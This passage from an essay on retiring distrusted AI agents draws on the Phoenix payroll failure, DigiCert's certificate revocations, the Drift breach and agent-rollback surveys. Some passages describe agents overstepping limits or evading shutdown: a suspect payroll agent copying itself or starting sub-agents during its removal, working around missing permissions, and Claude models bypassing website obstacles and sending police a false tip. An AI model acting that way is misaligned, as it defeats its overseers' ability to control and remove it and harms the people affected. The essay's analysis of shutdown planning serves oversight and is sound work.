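Canada's federal government made the opposite mistake with its payroll, removing the old system before the new one worked. The Auditor General reported on this in 2017 and 2018.

Canada paid about 290,000 federal employees through a system that was some 40 years old. The government decided to replace it with Phoenix, which IBM would build from commercial payroll software. It also decided to move the payroll work of 46 departments to a new centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick, where about 550 staff would replace 1,200 pay advisers. It expected to save about C$70 million a year.

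In 2012 IBM estimated that Phoenix would cost C$274 million to build and introduce. The officials in charge had a budget of C$155 million. Rather than ask for more, they removed or postponed more than 100 of the 984 planned functions, including one for calculating back pay. They also cancelled a trial in a single department that could have shown whether Phoenix was ready.

Phoenix went live in two stages, in February and April 2016. By then most of the experienced advisers had gone, and many of the people at Miramichi were new to the work. Some employees received too little, some too much and some nothing. By June 2017 more than 150,000 employees were waiting for a pay problem to be dealt with, and uncorrected underpayments and overpayments totalled more than C$520 million. The Auditor General called the project an "incomprehensible failure" of management and oversight.

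The government could not return to the old system because it had shut it down and dispersed the people who knew how to run it. Its stopping threshold, as defined earlier, was above 100%. Everyone knew that Phoenix was failing, but turning it off would have left 290,000 people with no pay, which is usually worse than incorrect pay.

Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer estimated in 2019 that stabilising the Phoenix pay system and correcting its records would cost about C$2.6 billion by 2023. By 2025 the total cost had passed C$4 billion. Keeping the old system and its advisers for another year would have cost about C$70 million in lost savings, less than 2% of the 2025 total. Officials could have discovered the problem during that year, while the old system was still paying people correctly, although the delay would not have supplied the missing functions.

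The government announced in 2018 that it would eventually abandon Phoenix. It chose a replacement from the payroll software company Dayforce only in June 2025, and Phoenix continued to pay federal staff while engineers built and tested the replacement.

The payroll manager could make the same mistake when replacing her agent. If she cancels its contract and deletes its settings as soon as a new model produces one good pay run, she will have nothing to fall back on when the new model gets parental leave wrong. She can't safely restore the suspect agent's powers, but she can keep its instructions, its past calculations and a copy that has no access to the bank.

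### Old systems in the British and American governments

Governments run many old systems, though few cause as much harm as Horizon or Phoenix. A British government review published in January 2025 estimated that 28% of central government's systems were legacy systems in 2024, up from 26% in 2023. In the same month, the National Audit Office, which examines public spending, reported that departments had at least 228 legacy systems in March 2024. About half of those systems had no fully funded plan for repair or replacement.

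In July 2025 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, identified 11 federal systems that most needed modernising. Eight used outdated programming languages, and seven had known security weaknesses. The office had made a similar list of ten systems in 2019, when three of the agencies responsible had no written plan for replacing theirs. By early 2025 the agencies had finished modernising only three of the ten.

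Money is the reason officials give most often. The British review cited budgets that fund new projects more readily than the upkeep of old systems, and the government attributed the continued use of Horizon to "past under-investment, which can't be rectified overnight". In the United States, federal agencies spend more than $100 billion a year on IT, and about 80% of that goes on operating and maintaining existing systems, which leaves little for replacement. Agencies also struggle to find programmers who know the old languages.

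Most of these systems are old or poorly supported, and nobody suspects them of acting against their owners, so the figures show how slowly organisations replace systems when there is no emergency. An agency that discovered a system was diverting money would presumably fund a replacement sooner, though Horizon suggests that even a national scandal does not speed up the engineering much.

### Methods of removal, and how they change for an agent

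Engineers usually begin by mapping the old system's connections. They read its settings, ask its users and record every request it receives. The recording has to last long enough to include rare jobs. A 30-day log has about an 8% chance of catching a tax report that runs once a year, so a payroll log should cover at least one year-end.

Mapping works well for an agent in that its software can record every tool it uses. But the agent chooses its own steps and may use a tool next month that it has never used before. The payroll manager therefore needs to list everything her agent's keys allow it to do as well as everything it has done. She can immediately remove its access to any tool it has never used, probably without disrupting anything.

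Running the old and new systems side by side is the best protection against another failure like Phoenix. Both receive the same information, only one acts on it, and staff investigate any differences. Payroll suits this method because two systems can calculate the same wages while only one pays them. If 12 of 3,000 payslips differ, a clerk can check all 12 before payday. In customer service, the new system can draft replies that staff compare with the real ones but don't send.

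When a company replaces a legacy system, the old system normally keeps acting until the new one has been shown to work. With a suspect agent, the company should reverse this and let the new system prepare the payments while the old agent only calculates. The old agent can then no longer send money, but its figures are still useful as a check. Agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it would be with ordinary software, since both may have read the same false bank details. Some differences will be harmless, because a language model can answer the same question differently on different days.

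A company can also replace a system one function at a time. Engineers put a small program in front of the old system to route requests, and at first it sends them all to the old system. They then redirect one type of work, such as expense claims, to the new system and check that it works before moving the next. If something fails, they can send that work back within minutes. This limits the damage from a bad replacement, but the company must still be able to afford the replacement. The Post Office had mail transactions working on New Branch IT in two branches and still had to abandon the project.

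Engineers tend to move the easiest or least important function first so that they can learn from mistakes, but with a distrusted agent, the most dangerous function should usually go first. Suppose the payroll agent in the running example does seven jobs and each takes two days to move, for a total of 14 days. If the agent is misbehaving, the job of changing bank details causes $320,000 of harm a day and each of the other six causes $30,000, for a daily total of $500,000.

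| Order of withdrawal | Harm if the agent misbehaves throughout | Stopping threshold |
|---|---|---|
| All seven jobs end together on day 14 | $7 million | 29% |
| One job at a time, bank details last | $5.74 million | 35% |
| One job at a time, bank details first | $2.26 million | 88% |

If the owner starts by taking the handling of bank details away from the agent, a slow withdrawal is better than an immediate stop that costs $2 million, unless the owner is at least 88% sure that the agent is misbehaving. This holds only if the agent cannot do the same damage through its other jobs, for instance by inventing employees.

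Rehearsed shutdowns and Google's planned outages of Chubby resemble what engineers call a scream test, which means briefly turning a system off to see who complains. A test might last an hour at first, then a day, with someone ready to restore the system. If nobody complains, that is only weak evidence that nobody needs the system, because a one-day test has only about a 3% chance of falling on the day of a monthly job. The test should therefore supplement the map of connections, since each can reveal dependencies the other missed.

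Scream tests are even more useful for agents, because they also test whether the company can cut the agent off. If the manager withdraws the agent's keys for a day and a payment still goes out under its name, she has found a key or sub-agent missing from her inventory. She should run the test while she still trusts the agent. If she already suspects it, ending the test means restoring powers she has just managed to remove.

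### What is easier and harder about removing an agent

An agent should be easier to replace than Horizon in several ways. It usually works through the same interfaces as other software, and sometimes the same screens as the clerks, so a replacement can use them too. It also leaves most of its data in other systems. LargLenient needed a large team for years to get its customers' data out of the old products, but a payroll agent's employee records are normally in a payroll database that doesn't have to move when the agent is replaced. Many of the company's instructions to the agent are in ordinary English, which a payroll clerk can read more easily than a 30-year-old program.

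Those instructions don't fully describe what the agent does. A programmer who knows the language can work out from an old program's code exactly how it treats an empty overtime box, but nobody can work out how the agent treats that box by reading the billions of numbers inside a language model. The company has to rely on tests, which can miss rare cases. Horizon is hard to replace partly because it is so complicated, but its engineers can at least examine the code.

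Old software is also fairly predictable. Horizon has serious faults, but running the same version for another year will probably produce the same kinds of error, which people can learn to check for. An agent that has been harmless for a year may do something new when it receives an unusual request or its developer updates the model. The harm from keeping it for another year is therefore harder to estimate, which makes repeated extensions more dangerous.

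Repeated extensions may also be impossible. Fujitsu has supported Horizon for 27 years, whereas AI developers often withdraw models after a few years or less. A company that rents its model will have to keep replacing it, and that practice should prevent some of the neglect that left the Post Office with no alternative, unless each new model comes from the same supplier and fits the same hard-coded integration.

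An agent can also act while the company is retiring it. A payroll agent with access to company email might read about its replacement and, if something has gone wrong with its goals or an attacker controls it, start a copy of itself or move a job to a connection that is still open. The Post Office's Horizon system could do none of these things. Even a well-behaved agent could undo part of the withdrawal by working around a missing permission. The company should therefore keep the plan and the new system's keys out of the agent's reach, and take away its ability to create accounts or start sub-agents before moving its work.

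## What organisations do when told to cut something off at once

The Post Office could extend Horizon's contract whenever the end approached, but a regulator, a supplier or an industry rule gives some organisations only days or hours to stop using something. The companies that issue website certificates provide the fullest records of such deadlines, because they have to explain publicly every deadline they miss.

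### Website certificates and the 24-hour rule

A website certificate is a file that lets a browser check that it has reached the real site and not a thief's copy. A company called a certificate authority issues the file after checking that the applicant controls the web address. If the check was faulty, a thief may hold a certificate for somebody else's address. The authority must then revoke the certificate, which means publishing a notice that browsers should no longer trust it. Visitors may be unable to reach the site until its owner installs a new one.

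The CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, gives an authority 24 hours to revoke a certificate if the check on who controls the web address was faulty. It allows five days for many lesser errors. Browser makers can stop trusting an authority that breaks the rules, and few customers would then buy its certificates.

DigiCert, one of the largest certificate authorities, found a fault of the more serious kind in July 2024. Its customers could prove they controlled an address by adding a random code to the address's public records. The code should have begun with an underscore, but part of DigiCert's software had been leaving it out since about 2019. DigiCert said publicly that the risk was negligible. A commenter on its incident report disagreed, explaining that some services let anyone create a name under a shared address and rely on the underscore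 to stop users from passing certificate checks for the service's address. Without it, a user might have obtained a certificate for an address that belonged to the service.

In *DigiCert*, the company's report on the fault, Rowley counted 83,267 affected certificates belonging to 6,807 customers. DigiCert disclosed the problem at 02:17 UTC on 29 July and said it did not expect to miss the 24-hour deadline for revoking them. It then took 20 hours to list the certificates and email their owners, and counted the 24 hours only from 22:36. Customers running telephone networks, cloud services and healthcare systems replied that revocation would interrupt critical services.

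DigiCert refused every request for more time until less than three hours before the deadline, when it decided to allow delays until 3 August at the latest. It meant to revoke certificates sooner for customers who did not need the extra time. It revoked the last website certificate on the evening of 3 August, about 117 hours after sending the notices. Rowley wrote that DigiCert's systems had been ready to revoke everything within the 24 hours. Like the payroll manager, the company could cut off what it distrusted but chose to wait because of the disruption.

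### Too many emergencies to check

DigiCert had planned to refuse all delays, so it had not recorded which customers had a good reason for one. In *DigiCert*, a separate report on the missed deadline, Rowley (2024) writes that about 500 requests arrived when customers heard that "exceptional circumstances" might count after all. Checking these requests took staff away from helping customers replace their certificates. On 1 August DigiCert gave up and let every customer who had not yet finished wait until the 3rd.

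DigiCert never established how many of the emergencies were real. The company later doubted that the stated reasons were reliable, since customers had written them in a hurry and badly wanted a delay. Even if every request came from a different customer, only about 7% of customers asked for one. DigiCert stopped collecting requests, so demand may have been higher, but most customers probably received four extra days without asking. Some customers took the warning email for a scam, and others first heard the news on Reddit.

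If each request took half an hour to check, 500 would take ten people 25 hours each, which is longer than the original deadline. Anyone who may have to cut off thousands of customers at once therefore needs to know beforehand which of them provide a service that people cannot safely go without. An AI developer that had to withdraw a model would receive a flood of similar requests. The AI Kill Switch Act would have officials consider critical infrastructure, but in an emergency they would struggle to tell whether a hospital cannot manage without the model or has never tried to.

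DigiCert had attempted this kind of sorting two months earlier, over a much smaller fault. *Digicert* (Rowley, 2024) describes 10,926 certificates with wrong capital letters in a field giving the type of organisation. The rules allowed five days to revoke them. Customers who wanted longer had to explain what harm revocation would do, why they could not replace the certificate in time and when they could. DigiCert rejected excuses such as holidays, revoked 7,138 certificates on time and left 3,788 for later.

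Some of the later dates then slipped. By 12 June, 1,340 certificates remained, and 940 of them had a deadline of 31 July. Browser makers and other commenters criticised the delay, and DigiCert brought every date forward to June. Many of the remaining certificates had been delayed because one customer's replacement software had broken, but it was now working again. DigiCert revoked others before their owners were ready, and reported "significant outages and potential fines".

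The customers' dates were therefore more flexible than they had seemed, but enforcing an earlier one did real damage. In the July incident, where everybody had the same late deadline, DigiCert revoked nearly eight times as many certificates in five days. A common deadline leaves customers less to argue about. Customers also had more reason to hurry in July because the fault could have helped a thief, while hardly anyone thought the capitalisation error was dangerous.

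### The Alegeus court order

One customer, Alegeus Technologies, whose websites give people access to healthcare accounts, asked a federal court in Utah on 30 July to stop DigiCert from revoking the certificates for 72 sites. About an hour later, without hearing from DigiCert, the court barred it from revoking them for seven days or until a hearing. The order covered fewer than one in a thousand of the affected certificates and did not require DigiCert to delay revoking the rest. DigiCert helped Alegeus replace its certificates and revoked the old ones, and the court withdrew the order on 3 August at both companies' request.

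According to *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025), a CA/B Forum presentation to certificate authorities, Alegeus argued that millions of people could suffer if its sites failed, that it could face penalties and lawsuits, and that a week's delay would matter little. Alegeus also called the deadline "self-imposed", although the industry's common rules set it. The court did not have all the contract documents, including terms that allowed DigiCert to revoke certificates without notice.

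The judge had to compare an outage at a named company with a possible fraud against people nobody could identify, who had no one in court to speak for them. A manager who counts all of the outage and only part of the harm makes the same comparison. A business that depended on an AI agent could seek a similar order against a supplier about to withdraw it.

Palmer (2025), in *Mitigations needed for legal action imposing delayed revocation*, proposed two ways to prevent customers from delaying revocation through the courts. Browser makers could shorten the deadline until no customer had time to reach a judge, or they could expel any certificate authority that missed a deadline, whatever the reason. Roman Fischer, another participant in the discussion, objected that it would be unethical to make people choose between breaking the law and losing their business. Antonios Chariton doubted that expulsion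 would deter a large company that runs its own certificate authority, because the company might sacrifice a $10 million certificate business to avoid a $50 million outage. Likewise, fines for keeping a dangerous AI agent running change the owner's decision only if they cost more than the outage.

### Whether outages teach people to prepare

After the DigiCert incident, Ladd (2024), in *Lawyers, (no) Guns, and Money and the CA system*, doubted that certificate authorities could realistically carry out widespread revocations within 24 hours. A contributor, Tyrel, replied that they should revoke even faster, as soon as they had a list of certificates. Tyrel considered the resulting outages acceptable, even in critical systems, because they would encourage owners to keep spare certificates and automate replacement. With each extension, customers learn that they can manage without doing either.

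Palmer supported strict deadlines by pointing to Let's Encrypt, a free certificate authority that had failed to revoke millions of certificates on time. The organisation behind it then developed ARI, a system that prompts customers' software to fetch a new certificate before the old one stops working. DigiCert adopted ARI after its own failure. DigiCert also trained more staff to find affected certificates, gave them a six-hour target, and began monthly unannounced tests.

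These examples show suppliers learning from public criticism. They are weaker evidence that customers learn from outages, since neither supplier learned from its own website failing.

Many customers who were late in the May incident had also prepared. At one stage, two thirds of the outstanding certificates had some automation. These included 29% of the total that were held up by something other than the automation, such as a regulator or another company, 26% whose automation had broken during the replacement, and 11% whose automation could replace only certificates that were about to expire. An outage might have exposed the last two problems, but a rehearsal would have done so too, without interrupting a hospital. An outage would not allow a bank to skip an approval that the law requires.

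A standby AI model could fail in the same way as the certificate software. If engineers have tested it only in planned switches, with the old agent handing over its unfinished work, they don't know what happens when the old agent stops halfway through a pay run.

The rules have since become stricter and put more emphasis on practice. In March 2025 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, revised its policy to require certificate authorities to plan for mass revocation and test their plans. DigiCert removed "exceptional circumstances" from its procedures and told customers that running critical infrastructure would no longer be enough to get a delay. The CA/Browser Forum also voted in 2025 to shorten the maximum life of a certificate from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, and eventually to 47 by March 2029. At 47 days, a customer will replace each certificate about eight times a year, too often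 to do comfortably by hand. A company could get similar practice with an AI agent by switching it between two models on a schedule.

### Ivanti devices and Kaspersky software

On 31 January 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered federal civilian agencies to disconnect two products made by Ivanti by the end of 2 February, about 48 hours later. Staff used one of them, Connect Secure, to reach internal networks from outside, and attackers were using flaws in it to break in.

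CISA had first tried a restriction, telling agencies on 19 January to apply a temporary fix and look for signs of intrusion, but attackers found ways around the fix. The later order allowed agencies to reconnect a device once they had wiped it, installed updated software and replaced the keys and passwords it had held. Until then, staff needed another form of remote access or had to work in the office. CISA does not seem to have published how many agencies met the deadline, so the case is better evidence of how quickly an authority will demand a cutoff than of how quickly organisations complete one.

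Removing Kaspersky's antivirus software took longer, although agencies could easily buy a substitute. On 13 September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security, fearing that the Russian government could use the software to spy, gave civilian agencies 30 days to find it, 60 to plan its removal and 90 to begin removing it. By mid-November, 94% of agencies had reported, and about 15% had found Kaspersky products.

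Swapping one antivirus program for another causes little disruption, so most of the time allowed was for searching and planning. The order still did not cover Kaspersky code inside other companies' products. Congress banned that code too, from 1 October 2018, more than a year after the order. Pentagon contractors later had similar trouble finding Claude inside other companies' software.

### The Drift chat agent

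Drift is a chat agent that talks to visitors on companies' websites and passes sales leads to other software, such as the customer database Salesforce. In August 2025, attackers used stolen Drift tokens to copy its customers' data. No regulator set a deadline, so each company decided when to cut the agent off.

Salesloft, which owns Drift, and Salesforce revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. The payroll and personnel software company Workday (2025) learned of the problem three days later, then disconnected Drift and cancelled its tokens. On 28 August Google (2025) confirmed that the attackers had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection, and Google revoked those too. Salesloft took Drift offline only on 5 September, 16 days after the first revocation.

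That order makes sense if the tokens are the main danger, because the chat service can continue while the stolen tokens stop working. But Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* dates the intrusion from 22 March to 5 September, so it continued for about two weeks after the first revocation. Some customers had also connected Drift to other programs with keys that Salesloft could not revoke centrally, so they had to find and cancel those keys themselves.

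Drift was offline for 11 days. Its customers lost the chat window on their websites and probably lost some leads, though they could still use forms, telephones and sales staff. The basic chat service returned on 16 September, and other connections came back gradually.

Salesforce also disconnected Salesloft's main sales product, although there was no evidence that anyone had misused it. Salespeople could still make calls and load contacts from spreadsheets, but they could not open their forecasts or copy new activity into Salesforce. Salesforce restored the connection on 7 September (Salesforce Ben, 2025), and users then had to reconcile the two sets of records. When it cut the connection, Salesforce could not have known that the product had not been misused, and investigators needed time to check.

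### How often businesses shut AI agents down

Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026) found that 74% of organisations that had deployed a customer-facing AI agent had later rolled one back or shut it down because of a governance failure. The survey covered 2,527 senior decision-makers in ten countries (Mitchell, 2026, *Sinch survey finds 74% of firms rolled back AI agents*). The most common cause was a leak of customer data (31%), followed by false or embarrassing statements (21%) and being unable to establish what the agent had done (17%).

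The "three in four enterprises" figure in headlines (74%) covers only organisations that had deployed an agent. *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* (2026), an article about the survey, reports that 62% had agents in use. If the 74% applies to that group, about 46% of all the enterprises surveyed had shut down or rolled back an agent. A rollback may only mean restoring an earlier version, which leaves the agent running.

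The rate rose to 81% among organisations that called their safeguards fully mature. Sinch says this is because better monitoring reveals faults that other companies miss. But some companies may have improved their safeguards because an agent had failed, and companies with mature safeguards may run more agents. If each agent independently had a 24% chance of a rollback, a company with five agents would have a 75% chance of at least one rollback, and a company with six would have an 81% chance. One extra agent could therefore account for the whole difference. Sinch also sells communications software, and it recommends better communications infrastructure as the remedy for failed agents.

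The survey does not separate new agents from old ones. A company whose chatbot leaks data in its first week still has the staff who answered customers the week before, so it can stop the chatbot with little disruption. The 74% figure is evidence against a general reluctance to stop agents, but it is weak evidence about companies that have already let such staff go.

Some of these shutdowns may also be incomplete. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a survey of 202 technology and security leaders for the security company Cequence. About 30% of agent pilots had ended or stopped indefinitely, and many of the abandoned agents still had credentials and access to live systems. Only 32% of respondents could automatically detect and contain an agent's unauthorised action within minutes, while 55% needed hours and manual work.

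Detection can take longer still. In a poll of 685 chief information officers for the AI software company Dataiku, 68% of those in the UK thought they would need more than a day to detect a malicious agent, according to The News International's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent went rogue* (2026). Even a switch that works in one second is of little use until the organisation detects the problem. Cequence and Dataiku both sell products for managing agents, so they benefit when customers worry about losing control of their agents.

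### Whether anyone kept a misbehaving agent running

In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the effects minimal but restricted its models by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case from July, a Claude model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police complained that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report it.

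The suspension removed one power from every evaluation, including those in which nothing had gone wrong. It may have delayed some tests, but no customer was waiting for the results the way employees wait for wages. Anthropic's response is therefore weak evidence of what a company does when its business depends on the agent.

A better test would be a business that knew its agent was misbehaving but left it fully operational because it could not manage without it, but well-documented examples are hard to find. In the Dataiku poll, 31% of chief information officers worldwide had seen an agent break company policy in a way that affected the business or its customers, but the published results do not show how many left the agent running. Businesses have little reason to disclose such a decision, whereas the certificate industry's rules required DigiCert to explain its delay.

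In March 2024 journalists at The Markup found that New York City's chatbot for business owners was advising them to break the law, for example by telling employers that they could take workers' tips. The city kept it online with stronger warnings, and the mayor defended the decision. The case resembles that of a business that depends on an AI agent, but the chatbot only gave advice, and officials could have sent its users back to the city's website and telephone line, so pride in a new project explains the decision better than operational dependence does.

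### Comparing the deadlines

Removal could be slow even when a substitute was available. DigiCert could issue a new certificate in minutes, but customers had to install it. Agencies had to find Kaspersky's software before they could replace it. The quickest demands came from organisations that the outage would barely affect, such as CISA and Salesforce, while DigiCert hesitated because it had to answer to its customers.

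These cases are prominent and well documented, and they differ in too many ways to show how much each factor matters. The Pentagon's removal of Claude had a powerful authority behind it and capable substitutes available, yet it took longer than any other removal with a known end date.

| Case | Deadline | Time taken | Available substitute | Outside authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigiCert certificates, May 2024 | 5 days | 65% on time, the rest by about the end of June | New certificates, but some customers' replacement software failed | Industry rules, with pressure from browser makers |
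| DigiCert certificates, July 2024 | 24 hours | About 5 days | New certificates, which many customers installed by hand | Industry rules; a court protected 72 certificates |
| Ivanti devices, 2024 | About 48 hours | No published figure | Other remote access or office work | CISA |
| Kaspersky software, 2017 | 90 days to begin removal | 94% of agencies had reported after two months; no clear end date | Other antivirus software | Department of Homeland Security, then Congress |
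| Drift chat agent, 2025 | None | 16 days from first revoking tokens to taking the agent offline | Web forms, telephones and sales staff | None; Salesforce and Google cut their own connections |
| Internet access in Anthropic's evaluations, 2026 | None | Two months to detect and report one incident; time to suspend access not published | Tests without live internet access | None |
| Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 | About 6 months, later extended to 29 September | A little over 7 months | Other models, after rebuilding and security approval | President and Defense Secretary |
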